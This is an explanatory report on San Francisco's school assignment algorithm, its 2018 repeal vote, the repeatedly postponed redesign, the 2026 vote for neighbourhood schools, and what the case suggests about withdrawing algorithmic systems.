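# Withdrawing an algorithm already in use: San Francisco's school assignment system and what it suggests for AI

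## How San Francisco assigns pupils, and what the board voted in 2018

The San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) runs the city's public schools, and since 2011 it has used a computer procedure to decide which school each child attends. Families rank the schools they want, the district ranks the families by a set of priorities, and the procedure uses both rankings to assign places. In December 2018 the Board of Education, which governs the district, voted unanimously to replace this system for elementary schools. The system is still in use eight years later, and the district now expects to replace it starting with the children who enter school in autumn 2028.

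*Withdrawal*, or ending the use of a system already in operation, differs from deciding not to launch one because people already depend on the system's outputs and something else has to make the decisions afterwards. Governments and companies face the same problem with AI systems. San Francisco's attempt is useful to them because the district, outside economists and parents all documented it.

Accounts of the case tend to confuse the assignment system with the assignment algorithm. The *assignment system* is everything involved in placing pupils in schools: the application process, the priority rules, the algorithm and the staff who run it. The *assignment algorithm* is only the computer procedure within that system that uses ranked lists and priorities to assign places.

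### Why the district adopted citywide choice

San Francisco's neighbourhoods are sharply divided by race and income, so assigning each child to the nearest school divides the schools in the same way. In 1978 the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, alleged that the district and the state maintained a segregated school system, according to SFUSD (2011) slides introducing the new policy. For most of the time since, the district has used various forms of school choice to try to break the link between segregated neighbourhoods and segregated schools, according to Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*.

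The board adopted the present version in March 2010, and it took effect in the 2011–12 school year. Under its central rule, *citywide choice*, a family may rank any school in the city, however far from home. Robertson and colleagues quote the policy's three main goals: to "reverse the trend of racial isolation" and stop disadvantaged pupils from being clustered in a few schools, to give all children a fair chance at what the district's schools offered, and to be open about how the whole process worked.

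The idea was that if a child's address no longer fixed her school, and children from struggling areas got high priority, each popular school would draw pupils from all over the city. That works only if families in different neighbourhoods request some of the same schools, and if all families manage to make requests. In *What's Happening With Student Assignment* (2020), SFUSD acknowledged the second assumption, that all families would make equal use of the choices open to them.

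### From a ranked list to a school place

In January each family submits its list, which can be of any length. The system covers around 5,000 kindergarten children a year and 159 programmes in 72 elementary schools, according to *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District* (Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2022), a preliminary draft by researchers and a member of the district's staff. One school may house several programmes, such as a general one and a Spanish immersion one, and each programme has a fixed number of seats.

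Where more children want a programme than it can hold, priorities decide. The district calls them tiebreakers. According to SFUSD's *Tiebreakers*, a page that the district last updated in October 2025, the order at an elementary school with its own attendance area is:

1. children with a brother or sister who will still be at the school;
2. children who live in the attendance area and already go to a district pre-kindergarten or transitional kindergarten there;
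3. children who live in the areas with the city's lowest average test scores, a priority known as *CTIP1*;
4. other children who live in the attendance area;
5. everyone else.

A pupil with one higher priority ranks ahead of a pupil with any number of lower ones. For 2026–27 only, the district has added a temporary category, between the second and third priorities, for some pre-kindergarten pupils. Otherwise the order has barely changed since shortly before the 2018 vote, when San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, listed the same four priorities.

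The policy relies mainly on CTIP1, or Census Tract Integration Preference, to integrate schools. It gives priority to children who live in the fifth of the city's census tracts with the lowest scores. Acharya, Balakrishnan and Rosston explain in *Anything for my child* that the district uses place as a stand-in for race because a court case barred it from using race. Attendance-area priority applies at one school, whereas CTIP1 applies at all of them, so a CTIP1 child from across town comes ahead of a child who lives next door. But Allman and colleagues note that CTIP1 can favour families it was not meant to help in a fast-gentrifying area, and Acharya and colleagues found a parenting blog that advised readers to consider moving to a CTIP1 address.

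Many children still tie on priority, so the computer also uses random numbers. It draws a separate one for every pairing of child and school (Awadelkarim, Seshadri and colleagues, 2023, *Rank-heterogeneous preference models for school choice*), so a child with a poor number at one school may have a good one at another. Parents call the whole system "the lottery", although the random numbers only break ties between children with the same priority.

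A child who gets none of the schools on her list goes to her attendance-area school if it has room and otherwise to the nearest school with openings. In 2018–19 the district placed 11% of 4,713 students by these distance-based defaults, according to *Designing Defaults for School Choice*. Families learn their assignments in March. Those who disliked the result used to enter a second round, which drew roughly 1,200 families, including some late applicants, and a few smaller rounds followed. Since the 2025–26 intake the district has used waitlists instead of the second round, with up to five choices per child. According to SFUSD's *Student assignment policy*, updated in September 2026, 94% of kindergarten applicants who list their attendance-area school get into it.

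### Top trading cycles, with three children and three seats

The algorithm that economists designed for the district is a version of *top trading cycles*, which Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (2003) proposed for assigning pupils to schools. Its central idea is that a child can trade her priority at a school.

Take three schools, North, South and Hill, with one seat each, and three children.

| Child | Lives near | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
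|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | South | North | Hill |
| Ben | South | North | South | Hill |
| Cleo | North | North | South | Hill |

Ana and Cleo both have attendance-area priority at North, where Ana drew the better random number. Ben has priority at South. The procedure draws an arrow from each child to the school that child likes best, and from each school to the child with the strongest claim on it. Ana's arrow points to South, South's to Ben, Ben's to North, and North's back to Ana, forming a loop. Everyone in the loop gets the school they want, so Ana takes South and Ben takes North. The procedure then starts again with whoever remains. Only Cleo and Hill are left, so Cleo goes to Hill.

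An algorithm is *strategy-proof* if no family can get a better result by misstating its preferences. For example, if Cleo pretends to like South best, Ana and Ben still trade and Cleo still ends up at Hill. Misstating preferences doesn't help because a child can't affect loops that close without her, and when her own loop closes she gets her favorite of the schools still available. Strategy-proofness spares parents the work of second-guessing the system and removes the advantage of those with time to do so.

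Cleo still has a grievance. She lives near North, it was her first choice, and she had higher priority there than Ben, but Ben got the seat. Top trading cycles is not *envy-free*, which means that it can produce this situation.

The main alternative, *deferred acceptance*, does respect the priorities. Children apply down their lists, and each school provisionally holds the applicants with the strongest claims. Ben and Cleo apply to North, which keeps Cleo because she lives nearby. Ben then applies to South and displaces Ana. Ana applies to North and displaces Cleo because Ana has the better random number. South has no room for Cleo, so she goes to Hill. Ana and Ben each get their second choice instead of their first, and Cleo gains nothing, but no child has taken a seat over another with a stronger claim. Deferred acceptance is also strategy-proof, so the choice between the two algorithms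 is largely between satisfying more wishes and honouring the stated priorities.

### The algorithm the district actually ran

The textbook procedure's properties may not carry over to the software a district runs. The economist Alvin Roth was one of five volunteers who designed San Francisco's version and offered to build and monitor it for free. In September 2010, district staff told the team that they would write the software themselves because they worried about sharing confidential data (Roth 2010). Roth warned that the programmers would need "a good deal of care" to keep the design's good properties.

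Allman and colleagues report that from 2010 to 2018 the district used a modified form of top trading cycles that was neither strategy-proof nor envy-free, and that its description was vague. Acharya and colleagues show one way it could go wrong. As they understood the district's outline, the computer first made tentative offers at schools on a child's list and then looked for swaps, so a longer list gave a child more to trade with. In their example, a girl named Sheila wants only Lilienthal school, lists nothing else, and is assigned to a school she did not list. If she had also listed her attendance-area school, which she did not want, she would have received a seat there and swapped it for Lilienthal.

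Robertson and colleagues, by contrast, describe San Francisco's algorithm as a variant of top trading cycles and as strategy-proof. That fairly describes the 2010 design, but the account by Allman and colleagues deserves more weight on the code that ran. They worked with the district on this question, and one of them, Henry O'Connell, managed its student assignment project. Parents therefore had some reason to suspect that tactics could help.

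The district called the swapping step the transfer mechanism. It affected about 5% of families who enrolled in kindergarten, according to *What We Have Learned About SFUSD Student Assignment This Year*, a post by the local parents' organisation PPS-SF. In PPS-SF's *Informal Poll Results*, 69 of 96 readers said the district should not remove it. One defender argued that a swap "hurts nobody". A parent on the other side shared Cleo's complaint that swaps can override the published order of priorities. This parent had met a family from outside the attendance area whose child had got into a sought-after local school in the first round, and guessed that a swap explained it.

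The board sided with the minority in the poll. By October 2018 it had switched off the transfer mechanism for children entering in 2019–20, according to PPS-SF's *SFUSD Enrollment Updates* (2018). This fits the statement by Allman and colleagues that the district has used deferred acceptance since 2019. Awadelkarim and colleagues date deferred acceptance in San Francisco to 2014, which is hard to reconcile with either account. So some weeks before its famous vote, the board had already decided to drop the part of the algorithm that made it a trading procedure, in a separate decision that drew far less notice.

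### Four things a critic might want gone

A parent who wants the district to "get rid of the algorithm" could mean the algorithm itself, the priorities, citywide choice, or the application process. The district can change any of these without changing the others, and each change would address a different complaint.

Changing the algorithm alone does little about segregation. If families of different races and incomes list different schools, deferred acceptance will place them in different schools, just as top trading cycles did. Priorities are easier to alter, and when the board adopted the system, Roth (2010) expected it to adjust them from year to year while keeping the underlying procedure. Changing them proved politically harder than he expected. Two board members, Rachel Norton and Sandra Fewer, once proposed giving families in a school's attendance area a better chance than families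 from elsewhere, but they lost by four votes to three, according to SFBay's *SF school board rejects high school assignment plan*.

The most serious criticism of the system is that choice increased segregation. A 2016 staff analysis found that elementary schools were more segregated by race and by academic performance than they would have been if every child had gone to a neighbourhood school. But abolishing choice would not obviously fix this. According to SFUSD's *Ad Hoc Committee on Student Assignment* (2018), a set of staff slides from May of that year, neighbourhood schools would be only slightly more diverse, would preserve the city's segregation, and would divide children more by income than the existing system did.

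Applying also involves comparing 72 schools, filling in forms and meeting deadlines. The district found that White and Asian families were much more likely to apply on time than African American and Latino families. A CTIP1 priority does little for a child whose application arrives after the popular schools have filled. Better outreach or a later deadline could help without any change to the algorithm.

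### The resolution of 11 December 2018

Commissioners Matt Haney and Rachel Norton wrote Resolution 189-25A1, "Developing a Community Based Student Assignment System for SFUSD". The board's president, Stevon Cook, and vice-president, Mark Sanchez, co-sponsored it. According to Roth, in 2010 Norton had assured parents who wrote to her that the old system would be strategy-proof. The board approved the resolution unanimously after two public hearings in November and early December.

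According to the district's later summary, the board complained that the system had not reversed racial isolation, that families found it complicated, and that it was not predictable or transparent enough. The resolution's evidence on racial isolation was slightly out of date. San Francisco Public Press counted 23 schools in 2010–11 where one racial group made up at least 60% of pupils, and the resolution put the figure at 30 by 2015–16. The staff slides of May 2018, however, show 17 schools above 60%, down from 25 in 2008. The system had clearly failed to integrate the schools, but it is doubtful whether racial isolation was still growing when the board voted.

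In the resolution, the board told the superintendent, Vincent Matthews, to recommend a revised policy for elementary schools, with an implementation plan and timelines. The new policy was to serve historically underserved students, make it easier to attend a school that was reasonably close and accessible by public transport, and be predictable and transparent. Staff were to consult families and advisory bodies widely, and the board asked for an analysis of transport needs. The district later summarised these aims as diversity, predictability and proximity, which are hard to achieve together in a city with segregated neighbourhoods.

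When SFUSD (2018) announced the vote the next day, it stated that the resolution "does not immediately change the current student assignment system". PPS-SF had already tried to calm rumours among parents that choice was about to disappear, and had pointed out that the previous overhaul took about two years. Part of the delay after any vote would have been build time. According to the staff slides, a small change took five months to build and a major one seventeen, counted from the day the board settled on a policy. On that schedule, a new system would have received its first pupils in August 2021 if the board had fixed its details by May 2019, and in December 2018 the board had only asked for proposals.

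Robertson and colleagues write that in 2018 the district "voted to stop using and completely redesign" its algorithm. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), an earlier paper on the same case, states more accurately that the board "had voted to redesign the system". The error is understandable, since the board had publicly condemned the system and asked for another. It would be easy to make a similar error about the board's October 2026 vote for neighbourhood schools. Boehm (2026) reported that vote under the present-tense headline *SFUSD board backs neighborhood schools, ending elementary school lottery*, although the guarantee of a neighbourhood school begins only in 2028.

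San Francisco's algorithm placed eight more kindergarten intakes after the vote, and it has more to place. The case therefore provides no evidence of what happens when a public body switches such a system off, but anyone who reads that the city stopped using its algorithm will assume that it does.

### Withdrawal, repair and redesign

The *operator* of a system is the body that runs it and can switch it off, here the district under its board. The *affected public* is everyone whose life the system's outputs change, whether or not they use it, including children whose parents never applied. Besides withdrawing a system, an operator can *repair* it by changing its rules, data or model while it stays in use, *redesign* it by building a different system to replace it, or carry out a *rollback* to an earlier version. If it withdraws a system before the next is ready, it needs a *fallback* to make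 decisions in the meantime.

In 2018 the board voted to begin a redesign. Around that vote, the district continued to repair the existing system. The repairs included the removal of the transfer mechanism, a new priority at middle schools for children from four elementary schools in the Bayview neighbourhood, and the waitlists. As late as 2025, SFUSD's *Description of Updates to Policy 5101 Student Assignment to Create TK Feeders* (2025) proposed amending the old policy to place transitional kindergarten pupils closer to home. Turning the transfer mechanism back on would have been a rollback. The plan of October 2026 revives the old idea of a school near home, but it is not a rollback because it replaces the present system with a different one.

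The old system kept assigning pupils, so no fallback was needed. That spared families a year of improvisation, but it also meant the board was not under pressure to finish before a gap opened. The board has still not adopted the final text. Roth (2026) reports in *School choice in San Francisco* that, according to the district, the last vote is due on 13 April 2027.

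## The district's own record: eight years of redesign

The vote due in April 2027 will be the board's second on a replacement. In December 2020 it adopted a plan to divide the city into zones, but the district repeatedly postponed it. According to SFUSD's *Study Session 1 Recap* (2026), the zone plan is still official policy alongside the 2011 policy, but the district never put it into practice.

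### Two years of consultation

After the 2018 resolution, a committee of board members chaired by Rachel Norton took charge of the redesign. By December 2020 the committee had met 11 times, and the district had held 12 community workshops and 4 online information sessions, according to SFUSD's *SF Board of Education Approves New Student Assignment Policy for Elementary Students* (2020). Staff also studied other districts, and researchers at Stanford University simulated possible policies.

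The district gathered most of the public's views between January and March 2020 with help from PPS-SF, according to PPS-SF's *Student Assignment Policy Update* (2020). Families' comments had little to do with algorithms. According to SFUSD's *Community Engagement*, a summary of the consultations, families wanted good schools above all and thought assignment would matter less if every school were good. Most wanted a school near home, but not one they considered bad. They recognised that school choice can be unfair and can harm unpopular schools, but many still wanted to keep it. Many African American and Latino families distrusted the district's motives and feared that assignment by distance would hurt those with the least.

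Many people at the workshops also found it hard to comment without knowing where the zone boundaries would be. The complaint was reasonable, because whether a zone plan is good for a family depends almost entirely on which schools are in that family's zone.

### The zone policy of December 2020

The board adopted the zone policy by six votes to one on 8 December 2020. Families would apply to schools in the zone where they lived, and the district would guarantee every child a place in one of them. SFUSD later explained in a progress update that families could look outside their zone only for specific language or special education programmes. Staff expected to draw six to eight zones of 10 to 12 schools each, so a parent would compare about a dozen schools instead of 72.

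The district planned to integrate the schools within each zone by using *diversity categories*. Each child's category would depend on measures of the immediate neighbourhood, such as household income, English proficiency and race, and not on the child's own characteristics. The district would then use a computer to try to give each school a mix of categories. Oversubscribed schools would give priority first to younger siblings, then to children from public housing or historically underserved areas (a priority that would have replaced CTIP1), and then to children already in the school's pre-kindergarten.

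The policy would therefore have ended citywide choice but kept an assignment algorithm. Families would still have ranked schools, and the algorithm would have done more than before, balancing categories as well as applying priorities.

Commissioner Allison Collins cast the only vote against the new assignment policy. She argued that integration is about much more than an enrolment algorithm and that the district also had to address anti-Blackness (Garcia, 2020, *San Francisco School Board Votes To Change Elementary School Assignment Policy*).

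The text the board approved contained guidelines for drawing zones, but no boundaries, algorithm or diversity categories. The board had agreed on aims and a general method, but had left open nearly everything that would determine each child's school assignment. Staff proposed taking eighteen months to finish the work.

### Five postponements

| Announced | First intake under the new system | Reason the district gave |
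|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Autumn 2022 at the earliest | Original timetable |
| September 2021 | Autumn 2024 | More time to consult families |
| April 2022 | Autumn 2025 | Complexity of the zone maps; requests not to rush |
| September 2022 | Autumn 2026 | Uncertainty about which schools would stay and how many pupils each would hold |
| April 2025 | No date | "District circumstances" |
| May 2026 | Autumn 2028 | New schedule from the superintendent |

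The original timetable was unrealistic. It allowed eighteen months from December 2020, which would end in June 2022, three months after families would normally learn their school places for that autumn. This may be why Garcia gave 2023 as the first year. The district then lost much of the time to the pandemic. Superintendent Vincent Matthews announced at the time of the vote that the next consultation would wait until autumn 2021 because families were so busy.

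That consultation consisted of 16 online workshops and 417 survey responses. Most families cared more about a wide choice of schools than about a school close by, although they valued both. In January 2022 staff were still promising draft maps that spring and a final map in June, according to SFUSD's *Student Assignment Newsletter* (2022). On 28 April they told the board's committee that they needed another year.

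A zone map has to meet several conditions at once. Each zone needs enough seats for the children who live there, because the policy guarantees them a place. It also needs families of different backgrounds, or the diversity categories will have no effect. It must be small enough for children to get to school easily and give them access to language and special education programmes. Moving a border to improve the mix of families also changes the number of children and seats on both sides. SFUSD reported in *Implementation Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy for Elementary Schools is Extended* (2022) that community members and partners had asked for more time because of this complexity.

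Five months later the district postponed the plan again, this time because it didn't know how many seats it would have. Maps depend on each school's capacity, and a new superintendent, Matt Wayne, wanted to settle the district's goals before organising its resources. SFUSD's *Extending Student Assignment Policy Timeline by One Year to 2026-27* (2022) explains that the district would not assume a stable set of schools until discussions about those goals and resources had finished. Within about a year, the target date had moved from 2022 or 2023 to 2026.

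The district kept the new date for longer, but delayed the steps leading up to it. SFUSD's *Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy* (2023) scheduled public review of draft zones for spring and autumn 2024 and a board vote on the final zones for spring 2025. By October 2024, staff had postponed the consultation until spring 2025, when the board had been due to vote. Even so, SFUSD's *October 2024 Student Assignment Policy Update* (2024) described the move to zones as "still on track". The district was considering school closures at the time and planned to fit the zones to its decision, but it then shelved the closures.

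### What "district circumstances" meant

SFUSD announced in its *April 2025 Update* (2025) that the zones would not start in 2026–27. It gave no new date and cited only "district circumstances" as the reason.

The Frisc, a local news site, asked officials for more detail and got several different reasons for the delay. Superintendent Maria Su, who had succeeded Wayne, said the district was not working on the zones and would need another year or so to map them. But the Stanford team had had several maps ready for months and had said it could quickly draw new ones if schools closed. Su also cited the expansion of transitional kindergarten, an extra year of school for four-year-olds, but according to a district document, the changes planned there should not affect the zones. A spokesperson said the priorities were the budget and the district's new payroll and personnel software. Vanessa Marrero,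 the executive director of PPS-SF, suspected that the district was waiting to close schools first.

The budget and the software were serious problems. The district had to cut $113 million that spring, nearly a tenth of its budget, and its previous payroll project had failed to pay teachers correctly for more than a year. In 2024 Ben Rosenfield, a former city controller, had warned the district that it was unlikely to manage school closures, budget cuts and a new payroll system all at once, a list that did not include a new way of assigning pupils.

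Marrero's explanation is also plausible, because the district had already said in September 2022 that it could not draw zones without knowing which schools it would keep. Official notices can't settle the question, since they contain only the reasons officials chose to publish. The Frisc also reported in April 2025 that the document on transitional kindergarten had disappeared from the district's website. The board had recently postponed the changes described in the document, so staff may have removed it because it was outdated, though concealment is also possible.

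### The restart of 2026

In May 2026 Su announced that a new proposal would reach the board in April 2027 and take effect in 2028–29, according to GrowSF's *SFUSD Pushes Back Enrollment Overhaul* (2026). GrowSF, an advocacy group that backs candidates for the board, complained that a simple change should not take ten years. Its earlier *SFUSD prepares for major school reorganization* (2025) argued for merging half-empty schools.

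The new schedule reversed the order of the work. Since 2022 the district had wanted to decide which schools to keep before it drew boundaries. Now it planned to change the assignment system first, with closures or mergers in 2029–30 at the earliest. The Frisc reported that Mark Sanchez, who had co-sponsored the 2018 resolution, had earlier said it would be unconscionable to leap ahead to closures before trying the zones. But any closure removes seats from a neighbourhood, so the district may have to redraw its new boundaries soon after it starts using them.

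On 18 August 2026, at the first of seven planned study sessions, staff told the board what they had learned from several years of drawing zones. They said that the district's goals compete with one another and that assignment rules alone do little to change the diversity of schools. They also said that even large zones could not guarantee every child a seat close to home unless the district moved some programmes.

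About 40% of elementary seats belong to citywide or language programmes, which are not tied to any neighbourhood. The other 60% have to hold all the children who want an ordinary place near home, and some neighbourhoods have too few of these seats while others have empty ones. Staff presented four options: large zones, small zones, and two kinds of neighbourhood assignment. They told the board that none would work with the programmes in their existing locations.

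These findings weaken the case for the 2020 policy, which relied on assignment rules to integrate schools. They also help explain why the district's reasons for change shifted. In 2018 the board's first complaint was that the old system had not reversed racial isolation. SFUSD (2026) now justifies the change by saying that families find the process complicated and unpredictable. A neighbourhood guarantee addresses the families' complaint, but the district's 2018 slides had suggested that it would do little for integration.

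### Options A, B and C

*SFUSD to Replace School Lottery With Neighborhood-Based Enrollment System* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the three options that remained by October. Option A would have grouped nearby schools into small zones and guaranteed each family a seat at one of them. The board dropped it before the final discussion.

Option B guaranteed a seat at the neighbourhood school to every family that applied by the deadline, and let families apply to any other school in the city. Option C extended the guarantee to families who missed the deadline, but let families apply elsewhere only to citywide programmes, such as language immersion and schools that run from kindergarten to eighth grade.

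In a district survey of 2,725 families, 71% favoured Option B and 48% supported Option C, according to Maxwell. A later report, *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice* (Maxwell, 2026), put the figures at 72% and 48% of nearly 3,000 respondents and described them as the shares who said each option would meet their needs. The later description fits the numbers better. The two shares add up to about 119%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have accepted both options.

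The respondents were not a representative sample either. SFUSD's *School Reorganization* (2026) was an online form that made name and email address optional, so the district could do little to check who had answered or how often. The district also had no boundaries to show people, a problem workshop participants had complained about six years earlier. The preference for choice is still credible because the consultations of 2020 and 2021 found much the same thing.

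### The vote for Option C

On 13 October 2026, eight weeks after the first study session, the board voted five to two for Option C. Phil Kim, Jaime Huling, Matt Alexander, Lisa Weissman-Ward and Parag Gupta voted for it, and Alida Fisher and Supriya Ray voted against. The decision went against broad support among parents for keeping the right to apply to any school, according to KQED's *SFUSD Moves Closer to Neighborhood-Based Enrollment in Historic Vote* (2026).

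Supporters thought that individual families' wishes had together produced a bad result for the district. Some schools had hundreds of applicants for a few kindergarten seats, while others struggled to fill one classroom. Huling, the board's vice-president, argued that the complicated and unpredictable lottery drove families away, and that schools needed full classes and predictable staffing. Board members also pointed out that parents with time and money were better at working the system. Alexander thought the lottery let some families escape a struggling school but did nothing for the school they left. Su told KQED that parents should not have to "roll the dice" to get a good education for their children.

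Parents from the southeast of the city felt they needed the option of a school outside their neighbourhood. In some western neighbourhoods most families list their local school first, but in parts of the east and southeast very few do. Before the vote, parents urged the board to slow down because children in underserved areas might end up in schools without the programmes and staff that others had. Roberto Guzman Rivera, a parent at Guadalupe Elementary, asked why the district was not concentrating on absenteeism, suspensions and low reading levels among Black and brown pupils. The head of Coleman Advocates, a group that campaigns for the city's children, wanted town halls to find out about family needs that a survey would miss.

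Before she voted no, Fisher said that no assignment system would succeed unless the district dealt with the resources of its schools. Collins had said something similar in 2020, and so had the families at the workshops that year.

The disagreement is largely about timing. Hardly anyone in the debate denied that schools in the southeast need more investment, and the district has promised to invest first in the most underserved neighbourhoods. If that money improves those schools before 2028, losing the right to apply elsewhere will harm families much less. If it doesn't, Option C will keep children in schools that their parents have been avoiding for good reasons. The district had to cut a tenth of its budget in 2025, so it can't easily promise that the schools will improve in time, and the board will not consider the detailed investment plan until April 2027.

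Option C protects families who miss the application deadline, who are disproportionately African American and Latino. Under Option B, they would have lost the guarantee. These parents probably also miss online surveys, so the 71% may underrepresent the people with the most to gain from Option C.

Even Option C will not remove competition for places. Families will still apply to language programmes and to schools that run through eighth grade, and the district still has to write the tiebreakers that decide who gets in. These and other citywide programmes now hold about two-fifths of all elementary seats.

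### Since the vote

Less than two weeks later, when the replacement still had no details, Boehm (2026) reported in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* that many parents who loathed the lottery expected to dislike the new system even more. They doubted that the district could create enough good neighbourhood schools.

The board's membership is also changing. Eight candidates ran for three seats in November 2026, and Kim won re-election (Boehm, 2026, *Phil Kim wins school-board reelection, other GrowSF candidates likely to win*). The other two seats went to Tim Tung and Autumn Brown Garibay, neither of whom had voted in October. GrowSF supported all three winners, and financial support for them totaled more than $400,000 (Boehm, 2026, *Tim Tung, Autumn Brown Garibay win final two S.F. school board seats*). At least three of the five members who voted for Option C will remain on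 the seven-member board, so the plan needs at most one newcomer's vote. GrowSF has long wanted a simpler and more predictable system, which makes a reversal in April look unlikely.

As in 2020, the board has chosen a direction before settling the attendance boundaries. As of mid-November, the district was preparing to meet families in their schools and neighbourhoods to work out the details. Families can sign up through SFUSD's *Neighborhood Schools Community Workshop Registration*, and the workshops will have childcare, snacks and interpretation. Demographers are to help draw the boundaries, and families should learn in spring 2027 which school serves their address.

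### Nine entering classes

If the timetable holds, the old system will have assigned nine more years of kindergartners after the board voted to replace it, from autumn 2019 through autumn 2027. At 4,700 to 5,000 children a year, that is about 42,000 to 45,000 in total. Those who started kindergarten in 2019 will reach high school in autumn 2028, when the new system is due to take its first pupils.

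The district may miss its timetable. In 2018, staff allowed seventeen months for a major change. At that pace, a policy settled on 13 April 2027 would be ready in September 2028, after the first pupils are due in class. Applications normally open the previous October, about six months after the policy is settled. Option C should need less software than zones with diversity categories, because most families could accept their neighbourhood school. But the district has to redraw every attendance area, and its last plan stalled over drawing maps. It may also have to move programmes between schools.

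The staff time spent on the redesign is harder to estimate. The district's notices list committee meetings, workshops, newsletters and several rounds of maps, but not the hours they took or the other work that staff put aside. Much of that effort went into a zone policy that the district has now dropped.

The delay was not entirely a loss to families, however. If the district had launched its zones in 2022 without moving its programmes, it would have promised children a school within reasonable distance but, according to its own staff's later account, would not have had enough seats for all of them.

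## Application data and parents' accounts: what went wrong

The board wanted a new system because families found the old one frustrating and because it had not integrated the schools. Robertson and colleagues tried to explain both failures by comparing what the district had expected of families with what parents did.

The researchers interviewed 13 parents by phone, for 45 minutes each, between February and August 2020. They searched Reddit for threads about the "school lottery", found 12, and kept the 128 posts in which people described their own experience. They also analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017, which a local journalist obtained through a public records request. Each record lists the schools a family ranked, the school the computer assigned, and the school where the child enrolled.

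### What the applications show

About 15% of applicants had CTIP1, the priority for children from areas with the lowest test scores. About 45% of this group was Hispanic, and it included just over half of all Black applicants.

| Kindergarten applicants, 2017 | With CTIP1 | Without CTIP1 |
|---|---|---|
| Got their first choice | 96% | 58% |
| Schools ranked, on average | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Third graders meeting the English standard at the school where they enrolled, on average | 45.0% | 57.2% |

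The gaps in the last two rows are far too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is 43.2% to 46.7% for CTIP1 children's schools and 56.5% to 57.9% for other children's schools.

The system served disadvantaged children extremely well if judged by how often they got their first choice, but not if judged by the schools they ended up in. A first-choice rate measures how well the algorithm satisfied families' lists, regardless of which schools were on them. Suppose one family has no car and lists a half-empty school three blocks away first, while another lists a famous school across town first and gets its third choice. By this measure, the first child's assignment is a complete success and the second's is a disappointment, even if the second child's school has far better results. An algorithm can satisfy the lists almost perfectly and still produce unequal results, because the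 lists are already unequal.

The system did help these children attend higher-scoring schools. At the average CTIP1 child's neighbourhood school, only 31.6% of third graders met the standard. CTIP1 children enrolled in schools that scored 13.4 points higher, a little over half the gap to the other children's average. Around three-quarters of them went to school outside the CTIP1 areas. The data can't separate the effect of the priority from that of citywide choice, but a plan that removes most choice puts this gain at risk.

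Test scores are a rough measure of how well a school teaches, since they partly reflect who attends it. A school full of poor children can teach well and still have low scores. This weakens the table as evidence about teaching more than as evidence about integration. The board had wanted to stop disadvantaged pupils from clustering in a few schools, and the gap in scores suggests that many still did.

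The list lengths are harder to interpret. White families ranked 16.5 schools on average, and Robertson and colleagues take this as a sign that privileged families were behaving strategically. But the long lists may only have been insurance, because a family with a 58% chance of its first choice needs more backups than one with a 96% chance. In the 2018–19 applications, Allman and colleagues found that the median list had 10 programmes for White children, 4 for Asian children, 3 for Latino children and 2 for African American children. Differences by race and income remained after they controlled for CTIP1, so the priority can't be the whole explanation. Allman and colleagues had heard that families also differed in what they knew about schools, how much time they had, and how well they understood the process.

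### Four assumptions about families

Robertson and colleagues argue that the case for the system depended on assumptions about how families would behave, and that four of these were wrong.

One assumption was that parents would accept a result as fair once someone had explained the procedure. None of the 13 parents felt that they clearly understood it, and one said it "could be bingo in the background for all I know". Another parent took a bad first result calmly because there were more rounds to come. When the second round changed nothing, this parent began to doubt that following the rules would ever work.

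Robertson and colleagues attribute parents' tactics to a misunderstanding of a strategy-proof algorithm. But the code that assigned children to schools until 2018 was not strategy-proof, so some of the distrust was justified, and better leaflets would not have fixed the problem.

The district also assumed that all families would take part equally. One parent, who had no car and whose child had special needs, asked a district counsellor for advice, who told them about a school three blocks uphill. The parent could not imagine getting a kindergartner up there in the rain. The family could rank any school in the city, but that was of little use to them. Other families applied late or not at all. San Francisco Public Press reported in 2015 that this group included 21% of African American and 15% of Latino families, compared with 4% of White and 3% of Chinese American families.

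The third assumption was that parents would judge schools accurately, so that competition for pupils would push weak schools to improve. The economist Parag Pathak had made this argument for choice systems in general. In practice, many parents relied on one another. San Francisco Public Press interviewed Scott Tanabe, a planner at a technology company, who had a five-tab spreadsheet of test scores, languages and after-school programmes. He and his wife got it from another parent, and it was circulating among affluent, educated families. Their first choice was Grattan Elementary, which had been unpopular fifteen years earlier. Its revival began when ten neighbourhood families, most of them White, asked the district to let them enrol together. Demand for Grattan seems to have depended at least as much on which families went there as on any change in the teaching.

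Schools that lose this competition can't easily respond. SFUSD acknowledged in 2020 that budgets depend on enrolment, so an unpopular school has less money and must spend time recruiting. The district also believed that CTIP1 had stigmatised good schools in the priority areas by marking those areas as places to leave.

Finally, the district gave local children priority on the assumption that local schools could hold them. But it had drawn some attendance areas with more children than the school could seat. Grattan had 1,202 applicants for 67 kindergarten places in 2013. One parent on Reddit learned that their child might not get into their attendance-area school, and feared that getting the child to one further away would be impossible. Yet 54% of kindergarten applicants in 2013–14 did not list their attendance-area school. The shortage of local places was a serious problem mainly for people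 who lived near popular schools.

Robertson and colleagues recommend clearer information about schools and the chances of admission, and an easier appeals process for families. They also suggest letting parents state how much they care about things like distance or language programmes instead of ranking schools by name. These changes would mostly address families' frustration. The researchers doubt that any algorithm of this kind can do much for unpopular schools, because filling them would mean overriding some families' wishes. They concede that they can't explain why families' preferences differ so much by race and income, since they interviewed too few of the families concerned.

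### Did the algorithm segregate the schools?

Robertson and colleagues write that segregation increased after the district began using the algorithm, but they did not test whether the algorithm caused the increase. The longest record is in SFUSD's *Facing Our Past, Changing Our Future, Part II*, a history of the district's assignment plans since 1971. Its figures use different definitions from later counts.

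| Year | Segregated schools | Definition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 1 | One group above 45% (40% at some schools), or fewer than four groups | SFUSD |
| 1998 | 34 | Same | SFUSD |
| 2008 | A quarter of all schools | One group above 60% | SFUSD |
| 2010–11 | 23 | One group at 60% or more | San Francisco Public Press |
| 2013–14 | 28 | Same | San Francisco Public Press |
| 2015–16 | 30 | Same | The board's 2018 resolution |
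| 2018 | 17, down from 25 in 2008 | One group above 60% | District staff slides |
| 2019 | A quarter of elementary schools | One group above 60% | SFUSD |

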